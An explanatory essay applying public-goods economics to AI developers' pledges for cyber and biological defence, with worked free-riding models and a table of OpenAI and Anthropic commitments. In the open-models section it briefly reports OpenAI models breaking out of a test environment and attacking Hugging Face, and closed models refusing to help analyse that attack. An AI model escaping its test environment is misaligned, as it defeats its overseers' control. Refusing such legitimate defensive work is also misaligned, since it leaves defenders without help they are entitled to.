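# Voluntary funding of societal defence by AI developers: the economics of privately provided public goods

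## Why defence against AI-enabled harm is a public good

Societal defence is the protection of people and institutions outside the AI companies against harms that AI makes easier to cause, such as cyberattacks and engineered disease. It includes watching for outbreaks and repairing flaws in software that millions of organisations run. Governments, charities and software users pay for parts of this work. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now voluntarily pay for parts of it too, in cash and in credits (free or discounted use of their models, usually valued at list price). Their pledges differ widely in size.

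Much of what this money buys is what economists call a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its provider cannot easily exclude people who don't pay. National defence is the textbook case. Since people who pay nothing are still protected, each has a reason to let others pay. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from a public good but pays nothing, or less than their own benefit would justify. Whether voluntary gifts can pay for enough societal defence is therefore a new case of a question economists studied long before AI.

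In a single week in October 2026, an outage took down a large share of websites. Nearly 70% of the world's websites run on PHP, a free programming language. Quintin (2026) wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a small number of volunteers maintain PHP in their spare time. Everyone who visits those sites depends on the volunteers' work, but hardly anyone pays for it.

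### The two properties

A public good is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable, while a private good, such as rice, is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates these terms with everyday examples. Rice is rivalrous because if Bob eats a grain, Sally cannot eat it. Music is non-rivalrous because Bob's enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing away from Sally's. The light from a streetlight is non-excludable because Bob cannot stop Sally from walking home by it, even if he paid for it. Some goods have only one of the two properties. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource because they are rivalrous but it is hard to stop people from catching them. A film in a cinema is a club good because it is non-rivalrous but people without tickets can be kept out.

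Whether a good is public does not depend on who supplies it. A company can pay for a public good, and governments supply many private goods.

Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* dealt with goods that everyone consumes together, so one person's use does not reduce another's. Samuelson later described the paper as a mathematical exposition of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Textbooks tend to credit Samuelson with the two-property definition of public goods, but Richard Musgrave was the first to use it, in 1969, according to the historian of economics Desmarais-Tremblay in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*.

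Whether a good is rival or excludable depends partly on circumstances. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters restrict access. Law, custom and choice matter as much as technology, which is why three examples of defence against cyberattack differ in these properties.

### Three kinds of defence

The first example is a patch (a correction to faulty code) for a widely used open-source library. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own products, and "open-source" means that anyone may read, copy and use it free of charge. In 2021 researchers discovered a flaw, now known as Log4Shell, in one such library, log4j. The flaw had been in the code since 2013 and exposed tens of millions of devices, according to Brookings' *Strengthening digital infrastructure*. Once someone has written a patch for such a flaw, a bank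 can install it without leaving less of it for a hospital, and neither has to pay for it, so the patch passes both tests of a public good.

Sharma (2023) argues in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (North Carolina Law Review) that open-source code is a pure public good but its maintenance is rivalrous, because an hour that a maintainer spends on one report is an hour lost to another. One industry study that Sharma cites found that 94% of projects are kept alive by fewer than ten developers each, and that at least 23% have only one developer contributing code. A US government review board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the log4j flaw in 2013. The volunteers who ran the project did not have the resources for such a review.

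AI makes this scarcity easier to see. Models can produce suspected bugs far faster than people can check them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by Microsoft and the code-hosting site GitHub in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reported that AI coding tools also add to the ordinary review work of maintainers, many of whose projects lack reliable funding. So a gift that produces more bug reports takes up maintainers' time, while a gift that pays someone to fix bugs saves it, even if both are labelled open-source security.

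National defence covers everyone in the country whether they act or not, whereas a software patch is available to everyone but protects only those who install it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the vulnerability was. According to Sharma, 60% of the devices affected by Log4Shell were still unpatched nearly half a year after its discovery.

Suppose a security firm watches for new attacks and sends warnings only to paying members. The warnings are non-rivalrous, since a thousandth reader takes nothing from the other 999, but the firm can exclude non-payers, which makes them a club good. The firm can cover its costs from fees, while someone who releases a free patch cannot. However, charging fees shuts out people whom the firm could have warned at almost no extra cost. If the firm put the same warnings on an open website, they would become a public good. Sharma writes that scholars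 class cybersecurity information as a public good, although firms can make it excludable by keeping it proprietary.

A security scan of one water utility's own code is a private good. The utility runs old control systems that nobody else has in quite the same form, so the results are of little use elsewhere, and the engineers who do the scan cannot work at another utility the same day. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), draws a similar distinction between general-purpose patches, which it wants to be open-source, and the bespoke repairs that some systems need. But the scan also benefits the utility's customers, who keep their water supply whether or not they helped pay for the work.

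Economists call such side effects on outsiders externalities, which are positive if the outsiders welcome them and negative if they don't. Every public good creates positive externalities, but many private goods do too. A beekeeper's bees, for example, pollinate the neighbour's orchard. In computing, these spillovers can reach far because a small attack can spread through connected systems. In 2017 a single piece of self-spreading code disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). A machine that resists such code also protects the machines it would otherwise have infected, just as a vaccinated person makes everyone they meet a little safer from infectious disease.

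Credits are a private good, since the developer chooses who gets them and the computing power they buy can serve only one user at a time. Whether they produce a public good depends on how the recipient uses them. A patch for a free software library is a public good, while a scan of the recipient's own network is a private good with spillovers.

### How much defence is enough

For a private good, each buyer compares the price with their own benefit, and the matter ends there. A public good needs a different rule, because one unit serves everybody at once. Samuelson's 1954 condition supplies it: the efficient amount is the one at which the benefits of one more unit, added up over all the people who benefit, equal the cost of that unit. In symbols,

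MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = c

where G is the amount of the public good, MBᵢ(G) is the most that beneficiary i would pay for one more unit when G units already exist, and c is what that unit costs. Measured in dollars of spending, the efficient level of defence is the amount at which one more dollar of defence is worth exactly one dollar to everyone who benefits, taken together.

In his lecture *Public Goods and Private Goods*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom describes two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, deciding how large a flat to rent. If the amounts that each would pay for another square foot add up to more than the rent on it, they should take a larger flat, because they can split the extra rent so that both are better off. If the amounts add up to less than the rent, both can gain from a smaller flat. They run out of such gains only when the sum equals the rent.

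Suppose a bank, a hospital and a water utility all run the same open-source library. A month of a skilled maintainer's time costs $60,000. The maintainer fixes the worst flaws first, so each month of work is worth less than the one before. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

| Month of maintenance | Worth to bank | Worth to hospital | Worth to utility | Worth to all three | Cost |
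|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 50 | 40 | 160 | 60 |
| Second | 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Third | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Fourth | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 60 |

The efficient level is three months, where the summed benefit has fallen to exactly the cost. If the bank decides alone and counts only its own benefit, it pays for the first month, which costs $60,000 and is worth $70,000 to it, but declines the second, which is worth only $50,000 to it. The second month would have been worth $120,000 to the three together, twice its price. The bank's decision makes sense for the bank, but it leaves out the $70,000 benefit to the other two.

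If each month must have a single payer, neither the hospital nor the utility will make up the difference. Suppose the bank has bought one month and the others have bought none. If the bank withdrew, it would save $60,000 and lose a month worth $70,000 to it. A second month would also cost $60,000, but it is worth only $50,000 to the bank, $40,000 to the hospital and $30,000 to the utility, so none of them will buy it. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no contributor wants to change its gift, given the gifts of the others. It is the only equilibrium here, though an equilibrium need not be fair or sensible. All three would be better off if they split the cost of the second month equally, at $20,000 each, but none of them can bring that about by changing its own gift alone.

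The total can also fall to zero. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains 25. But whoever pays alone loses 50 while the other gains 100, so neither pays and there is no station.

The shortfall also arises when the good can be bought in any amount, not just in whole months. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two people each get a benefit of √Y from Y units of a public good that costs 1 per unit. One more unit is then worth 1/(2√Y) to each of them and 1/√Y to the two together. The pair does best at Y = 1, where the joint value equals the cost, but a person who counts only their own benefit stops at Y = 1/4. At that point, another unit would be worth 2 to the pair and cost 1. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) also find that when two households both give voluntarily,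 their summed benefit from one more unit is 2, whereas Samuelson's condition requires 1.

Samuelson's condition gives the efficient amount of defence but does not settle who should pay for it. One answer, known as Lindahl taxes, is to charge each beneficiary its own benefit from the last unit. In the table, that means 30 a month for the bank, 20 for the hospital and 10 for the utility, and at those prices each would want exactly three months. But nobody can look up these benefits, and a hospital that expects to be billed in proportion to the benefit it reports has a reason to underreport. The efficient amount may also shift with the distribution of wealth, since what people would pay for protection depends on what they have. The examples here assume no such effect.

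### What is unusual about AI developers

AI developers differ from the bank and the hospital in several ways that affect how the concepts apply, though they also run open-source libraries and could be a fourth column in the table.

Musgrave's early account of free-riding, in a 1939 footnote that Desmarais-Tremblay reprints, relied on large numbers. Where many people share a cost, one of them can cut their payment without noticeably changing the total or provoking the rest. AI developers, by contrast, are few enough to see when one of them gives nothing, and rich enough that any one of them could pay for a good deal of defence alone. For scale, the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) estimates that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security.

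Developers also make the technology that raises the risk. CSIS describes how, in spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in important software. When attackers use these models, or rival models with similar abilities, the harm falls on people who had no part in building or buying them. This is a negative externality, like a factory's smoke, so one can see a developer's payment either as a gift or as part of the cost of its own product. Samuelson's condition does not settle which view is right. But unlike a donor to a lighthouse fund, a developer also affects how much defence the rest of society needs, through its decisions about what to release and to whom.

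Finally, developers sell tools that reduce the risk. The models that find flaws for attackers also find them for defenders, and CSIS notes that developers have released cyber defence products. A developer that gives credits to a hospital may therefore make the hospital safer and also gain a customer or a better reputation, whereas the bank in the table received no such private benefit. Economists use the term "joint product" for a private benefit that a giver receives along with the public good it funds.

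Control over the tools also gives developers a say in whether the defence is a public good or one they can withhold. Anthropic first opened Mythos to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Some governments and public bodies also had access, but Chatham House observed in June 2026 that most of the world did not. Anyone can use a patch that one of those partners writes for a free software library, but Anthropic decides whether a partner can use the model to guard its own network. The Paris Peace Forum's assessment is that most governments depend on developers' goodwill even to understand the risk, let alone to defend against it.

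## What AI developers have pledged, and which have pledged little

Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have put dollar figures on much of what they give for societal defence. The sums they pledged in 2026 total about $1.15 billion, of which $1 billion is a single OpenAI pledge. Almost all of the total is credits. The only part that either company plainly describes as a gift of money is Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security, about a third of one per cent of the total.

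A pledge can stall if the developer doesn't hand over the money or open the account or, when the gift is credits, if the recipient doesn't use them. A charity can bank a cheque and spend it next year, but unused credits do nothing for societal defence. Credits also cost the developer less than their list price, which normally includes a margin over the cost of running the model.

| Date | Giver and programme | Amount | Form | Recipients | Period or status |
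|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, cybersecurity grant programme | $1 million | Grants | Defensive security projects | Opening sum |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, same programme | $10 million | Credits | Defensive security projects | Addition to the programme |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits | About 50 organisations at first, about 150 more from June | For the model's research preview |
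| April 2026 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | $4 million | Cash | Open-source security organisations | Paid by August 2026 |
| 2026, after April | OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | More than $130 million | Grants | Groups working on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Not yet final when announced |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI, offer to water systems | Up to $1 million | Credits, model access, technical help | US states and utilities affected by attacks | Partly or wholly used |
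| 21 August 2026 | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software | Pilot grants first |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised model access, training, support | Essential services and others with small security budgets | Six-month target |
| 8 October 2026 | Anthropic, Cyber Mission | No sum reported | Models, staff, free scans | Security firms that serve infrastructure; open-source projects | "Long-term commitment" |
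| 18 October 2026 | Anthropic, Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | Shares | Broad public purposes, not reserved for defence | Subject to stockholder approval |

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI started small, opening its cybersecurity grant programme in 2023 with $1 million. It added $10 million in credits in February 2026. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, model access and technical help.

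On 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion, a hundred times the size of the February pledge, to help organisations that defend essential services on small budgets (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Its Daybreak programme gives verified defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. One tier offers general models, and another gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI promised priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It put the United States first but planned to include partner countries within weeks, and on 23 September it offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

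OpenAI's announcement is unclear about what the $1 billion covers. Its summary lists subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, but a later passage describes $1 billion "in subsidized Daybreak access". Under the summary, some of the money pays for people's time, whereas under the later wording all of it is model use.

"Subsidised" also differs from "free" in that the recipient may still pay part of the price. If a utility uses $100 of Daybreak at list price and pays $40, the subsidy is $60, but a company that counts all usage would record $100. If OpenAI counted that way and gave every recipient this hypothetical 60% discount, its $1 billion would include $600 million of subsidy. The announcement includes neither a discount rate nor a counting rule, whereas OpenAI specified "no-cost" credits in its earlier offer to water systems.

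OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027, or about $167 million a month. When OpenAI made the pledge, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak, including cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. If the new money went to the same number of recipients, each would have to consume, on average, $500,000 of model use and support in those six months.

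That is a lot for a small water utility to absorb. OpenAI says many of these teams lack the staff and specialised expertise of large companies, which is presumably why it includes training and is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a body that helps American state and local governments share information about cyber threats. A model can scan a utility's code overnight, but someone still has to decide which findings are real and install the fixes without cutting off the water. So OpenAI may well make the whole billion available while recipients use much less. To its credit, the company set its target in terms of use, and outsiders could check the result in March if the company published the figure.

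OpenAI explains the hurry by what it calls a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can close gaps before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) contains a similar forecast. In June 2026 the company expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, short-term funding makes sense for clearing old flaws. But software keeps changing after those flaws are fixed, and a six-month pledge does not fund the maintenance a library needs in its second year.

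On the same day as the pledge, OpenAI announced more than 35 security products and services from partner companies that run on its models. These may well improve defence, but they are commercial offerings for businesses, and OpenAI lists them separately from the $1 billion.

Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote in March that the foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This is separate from the company's $1 billion for Daybreak, and covers medical research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience, the foundation's term for helping society cope with the risks of more capable AI. It also counts towards an older commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. Neither Taylor's update nor the foundation's later account of its resilience work gives the split between those two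 causes.

That later account, *Resilience in the age of AI*, is by Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme. It reported that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants, which at that point were neither paid nor public. The grants equal about 13% of the foundation's planned spending for the year and about 0.5% of the $25 billion.

Only part of the $130 million is for societal defence. The programme has four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models themselves, and AI's effects on young people. The first two clearly count as societal defence, but research on how chatbots affect teenagers mostly doesn't. Model safety is borderline because much of it concerns what happens inside AI companies. Zaremba doesn't say how the money is divided among the four areas. Cybersecurity was a later addition, as Taylor's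 March update named only the other three as the initial areas.

Still, the foundation's grants can pay for things that free model use cannot, such as the wages and equipment a laboratory needs to develop better protective masks. Zaremba wants to fund this kind of work, along with outbreak detection, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. The foundation's pledge is the only one in the table with biological defence as a stated purpose.

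### Anthropic

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits last as long as the model remains a research preview, so the programme has no fixed end date.

Anthropic's list price for the model is $25 per million tokens it reads and $125 per million it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At those prices, $100 million in credits pays for 4 trillion tokens of reading or 800 billion tokens of writing. Security work needs both, so a real project would get a mixture.

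The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, which could all afford to pay for the model themselves. Other participants are nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The headline sum therefore doesn't show how much support goes to defenders who would otherwise have gone without. A credit might save a bank money it would have spent anyway, or it might pay for a scan of a volunteer project that nobody would otherwise have run. One argument for including the rich firms is that hundreds of millions of people run their software and are protected when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw that attackers could have used against them.

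By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. If these 200 or so organisations used the full $100 million in credits, they would average $500,000 each. The June update contains no figure for credits used. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute because flaws must still be verified, disclosed and patched, and Anthropic wrote in the same update that these steps had become the bottleneck.

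The $4 million is the only sum in the table that a giver has reported as fully paid. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, describes it as already donated. If skilled maintenance cost $60,000 a month, as in the earlier invented example, the donation would pay for about 67 months of one person's work. That isn't much for all of open source, but a project can spend cash on whatever it lacks most, including people to check AI-generated bug reports.

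In the same August announcement, Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits are meant to support three kinds of work: patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. All three can produce public goods. No one had received any of the $35 million at the time of the announcement, but Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and to name the first recipients within weeks.

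In the same post, the company introduced a paid service that let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 at normal usage rates. This also spreads defensive tools, but customers pay for it, so it doesn't belong in a total of gifts.

In October Anthropic began to offer hands-on help as well as access. Its Cyber Mission has one programme for critical infrastructure and another for open-source software. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

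The infrastructure programme provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to eleven founding partners, including the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte and the security firm CrowdStrike. These companies use the tools to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. It is hard to say how much of this is a gift. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that Anthropic had not specified whether the partners would get free access to its models or who would cover the computing costs. The programme is a substantial donation if Anthropic bears the costs and utilities get the work free. But the partners have paying customers, and if a utility pays a consultancy that in turn pays Anthropic, the programme is closer to a sales channel.

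Anthropic has also helped public bodies directly. The company said it had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*). An offer is again an early stage, and it would be more informative to know how many states accepted and what they did with the models.

The open-source programme, OSS Scanner, gives projects that sign up free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models, with an explanation of each flaw and a suggested fix. Anthropic created the service because it had too few reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000. Some maintainers had asked to see every finding,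 checked or not, and the new service sends them reports without human review.

The maintainers get their reports faster, but they take over the checking, and some of the findings will be wrong. The service is voluntary, so a project can leave if the reports are more trouble than they are worth. Even so, people whom Anthropic doesn't pay do much of the work of turning a free scan into a safer library.

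Anthropic's largest financial commitment may turn out to have little to do with defence. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. For every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board may choose to add another 2% of the shares. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it keeps control of the shares until the fund gives them away.

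The announced purposes do not reserve any of this for societal defence. The company's leading example is the effect of AI on workers, for which it had already committed $200 million outside the fund. It also mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists the beneficiaries as nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. Defence against cyberattack or engineered disease could fit under such broad terms. But if the shares were counted as defence money now, they would be far larger than every other figure, even though they may never go to defence.

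### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and run much of the computing infrastructure that other developers and their customers use. All three are launch partners in Project Glasswing, Amazon through its cloud business AWS, and they receive access to Anthropic's model, which they use in their own security work. They also help deliver the model by offering it to customers through their cloud services.

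Microsoft has also contributed staff time, through a pilot with GitHub to check AI findings for open-source projects. Unlike a scanning credit, this spares maintainers from having to check the findings themselves. Ranking developers by the dollar value of the model use they pledge would therefore undercount a firm that gives mainly through its engineers. Some developers also pay into funds shared by several firms, which a list of single-company programmes would omit.

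The three companies take part in defence in several roles, and their gifts are hard to express as a single sum. Their absence from the table therefore doesn't mean they give nothing.

### Who signed the August 2026 letter

Glasswing and Daybreak each belong to one company, so nobody would expect a competitor to fund them. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI organised in late August 2026, is a fairer comparison because any developer could support it without paying a rival. Its signatories warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread in the coming months, and they set out tasks for organisations in general, security and technology companies, governments, and frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models).

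They want the frontier companies to provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", above all for infrastructure operators with few resources. They also ask governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

The letter contains no amounts or deadlines. Frontier companies that signed it endorsed the idea that such companies should pay significant sums, but did not promise to pay any themselves. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported that OpenAI went further than the letter and made three commitments: subsidised Daybreak access for public bodies and other defenders, a scheme in which authorised partners test companies' defences with OpenAI's models, and continued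 publication of its security tools and findings. A week later OpenAI attached the $1 billion figure to the subsidised access.

Nearly 130 organisations backed the letter at its launch. OpenAI listed itself, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS among the signatories, along with banks, security firms and chipmakers such as AMD and Broadcom. Eight well-known companies were missing from the list: Meta, SpaceXAI, Apple, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

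Unlike the other six, Apple and Nvidia are launch partners in Glasswing. This gives them early use of a rival's or supplier's model for their own defensive work, but neither signed the August request for funding. A partner that finds and repairs flaws in its own products spends its engineers' time on work that also protects its customers, and both companies may support other defence efforts, so the missing signatures are not enough to show that they are free-riding. Their absence suggests that the ability to pay has little to do with who signs, since both are among the richest companies in the world.

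Absence from the list is weak evidence in any case. The list kept growing, and by 3 September OpenAI counted more than 150 supporting organisations, so one of the eight may have joined after the launch. OpenAI also had to approve each name. A competitor might agree with the whole text and still not want to appear under a letter on OpenAI's website. For a Chinese developer, it would also be awkward to join an appeal led by American firms at a time of open rivalry between the two countries over AI. A company could also have refused because it disagreed with the letter, or because it would rather give money quietly than sign statements.

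The signatures are equally weak evidence of giving. Google and AWS signed the same sentence about "significant funding" as Anthropic and OpenAI, and it binds none of them. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the rest in having published sums and recipients, so others can later check what they delivered. Meta, SpaceXAI and the other absentees neither signed at launch nor helped fund the programmes in the table. They may have given elsewhere, and for several of them this would probably involve open models.

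### Open models as a contribution

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral all release models this way. Their supporters argue that such releases themselves contribute to defence.

In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to make this case, with SpaceXAI and more than 25 other companies as founding members. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A few days earlier, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed a broader industry letter in favour of open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI soon signed it too, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also signed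 the August letter, so companies did not divide the same way over the two letters.

The practical argument is that a hospital that depends on a developer's closed model can use it only on the developer's terms, and those terms may not meet its needs in an emergency. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, had this problem in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked it. When its staff tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so the staff turned to open models that they could run themselves.

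Unlike credits, published model weights are neither rivalrous nor excludable, because one utility's download doesn't prevent another's and no one needs the developer's approval. This counts in favour of open models. By the definition of a public good, Mistral or DeepSeek supplies something closer to one than OpenAI does with a billion dollars of subsidised access.

However, attackers can also download the file without approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because developers can't revoke or update the weights after release. A developer that grants access selectively can try to give defenders a head start, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Nvidia replies that people can misuse closed models too, and the Hugging Face attack, which began with a closed developer's own models, supports this. Whether a particular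 release helps defenders more than attackers depends on how capable the model is and how quickly each side can use it.

Even if open models help defenders on balance, they do little to meet the request for funding. A small utility that downloads a free model still needs hardware to run it and someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. The August signatories asked for money, training and hands-on support as well as model access because such organisations lack all of them. Companies that publish weights, like those that give credits, also have business reasons to do so. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models. A release that would have happened anyway gives defenders another tool, but it doesn't pay anyone to check and repair code.

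## The case that voluntary giving will fall short

OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the defence funding with a published figure, while some of the world's richest companies have published no figures. The standard economic model of voluntary giving suggests that companies that don't give are not the main cause of any shortfall. In that model, a refusal hardly changes the total because the remaining givers contribute more, and the total is far too low even when every firm gives.

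The theory's modern form begins with the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he challenged the common assumption that people will act on a shared interest as they would on a private one. Even when everyone in a group would gain from the same thing, each may do best by leaving the work to others. Olson expected large groups to do nothing for their common interest unless someone compelled the members or rewarded each one individually for helping. He thought small groups might do something, but usually too little.

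AI developers are a small group, so the question is how early they would stop giving. Economists usually answer such questions with a model that Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published in 1986. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) report in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* that, twenty years later, the 1986 paper was the second most cited in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

### How much five firms give

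Suppose five AI developers each have wealth w of 100, in millions of dollars. Each divides it between its own uses, x, and a gift, g, to a common defence fund, so that x + g = 100. The voluntary total, G, is the sum of the five gifts. Each firm chooses its gift to make this expression as large as possible:

(1 − a) ln x + a ln G

Here a is the weight the firm puts on defence, set at 0.1 in this example. The natural logarithm, ln, makes returns diminish, so raising the fund from 10 to 20 is worth as much to the firm as raising it from 20 to 40. The expression includes only the total, so a firm values a dollar of defence from a rival as highly as a dollar of its own.

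A firm keeps moving money into the fund while the next dollar is worth more to it there. A dollar of own uses adds (1 − a)/x to the expression, and a dollar of defence adds a/G. The firm stops when the two are equal:

0.9/x = 0.1/G, which means x = 9G

Every firm that gives therefore keeps nine times the fund's total, G. The five firms together keep 45G, and what they keep and the fund must add up to their combined wealth of 500. So 46G = 500, and G is about 10.87. Each firm gives about 2.17 and keeps about 97.83.

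At that point each firm stops giving because one more dollar of defence is worth exactly $1 to it. That dollar is worth $5 to the five firms together, and the efficient level of defence is where this joint value has fallen to $1. A single firm values a dollar of defence at x/(9G) dollars of its own uses, so the efficient level requires 5x = 9G. Since 5x + G = 500, G must be 50, or 10 from each firm. The voluntary total is 22% of this efficient level, which counts only the benefit to the five firms.

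All five would be better off if each gave 10. They don't get there because each firm's best gift depends on what the others do. Rearranging the stopping rule gives

g = 10 − 0.9 × (the other firms' gifts)

If the other four gave 10 each, the right-hand side would be negative and the fifth firm would give nothing. A firm with wealth of 100 stops giving once the others supply 11.11. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, calculate this stopping point for every member of a group and use it to predict who will give. The member with the highest stopping point always gives. Others join in descending order of stopping point, until those already giving have enough wealth to push the total past the next member's stopping point.

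Firms also can't settle by luck on a better equilibrium. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, sets out the 1986 theorem that there is only one equilibrium, with one total and one set of givers. The theorem assumes that a giver who becomes richer wants more of both defence and its own uses. This assumption seems mild, at least for firms that behave like the ones in this model.

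### When one firm refuses

If one of the five refuses to give, the other four still follow the same rule, so 36G + G = 400. Each of them gives 2.70, and the total is 10.81.

The refusing firm has withheld $2.17 million, but the fund has lost only $0.06 million because the other four firms have made up 97% of the missing gift. Each of the four is about half a million dollars poorer, while the refuser keeps its whole $100 million and gets almost the same protection. The four have good reason to resent this, but the refusal mainly affects who pays. The fund is about $39 million short of the efficient level, and it would gain only $0.06 million if the refuser decided to give.

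Further refusals change the total only slightly. If four of the five firms drop out, the last gives 10 by itself, so the total is between 10 and 10.87 whether one firm gives or all five do. The total falls short because each firm decides when to stop giving by weighing the cost of its gift against its own benefit, ignoring the benefit to the other four.

The same rule also makes outside help less effective. Economists call it donor crowding out when public spending or other people's gifts reduce private giving. Here each firm cuts its gift by 90 cents for every extra dollar it sees others give. If a philanthropist adds 5 to the fund, the total rises by only 0.11 once all five firms have adjusted to it and to one another, so most of the philanthropist's money has in effect gone back to the firms.

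How much firms offset one another's gifts depends on a, the weight each puts on defence. A firm with a weight of 0.5 would cut its gift by 50 cents for each dollar others gave, so one firm's refusal to give would reduce total funding by more than at a weight of 0.1. But 0.1 is a high weight for a company whose main business is something else, and at lower weights firms offset more of each other's gifts.

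### Shifting wealth among the givers

Moving wealth from one giver to another leaves the fund's total unchanged, even if the two have quite different tastes. Warr (1983) showed this in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, and economists call it the neutrality theorem. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove a version with many private goods in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*.

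If the five developers have 102, 101, 100, 99 and 98 instead of 100 each, their combined wealth is still 500, so they still give 10.87 in total and each keeps 97.83. Their gifts become 4.17, 3.17, 2.17, 1.17 and 0.17. The richest firm has 4% more wealth than the poorest and gives 24 times as much. All five care equally about defence in this example, but an outsider who saw only the gifts might conclude that one cared deeply and another hardly at all.

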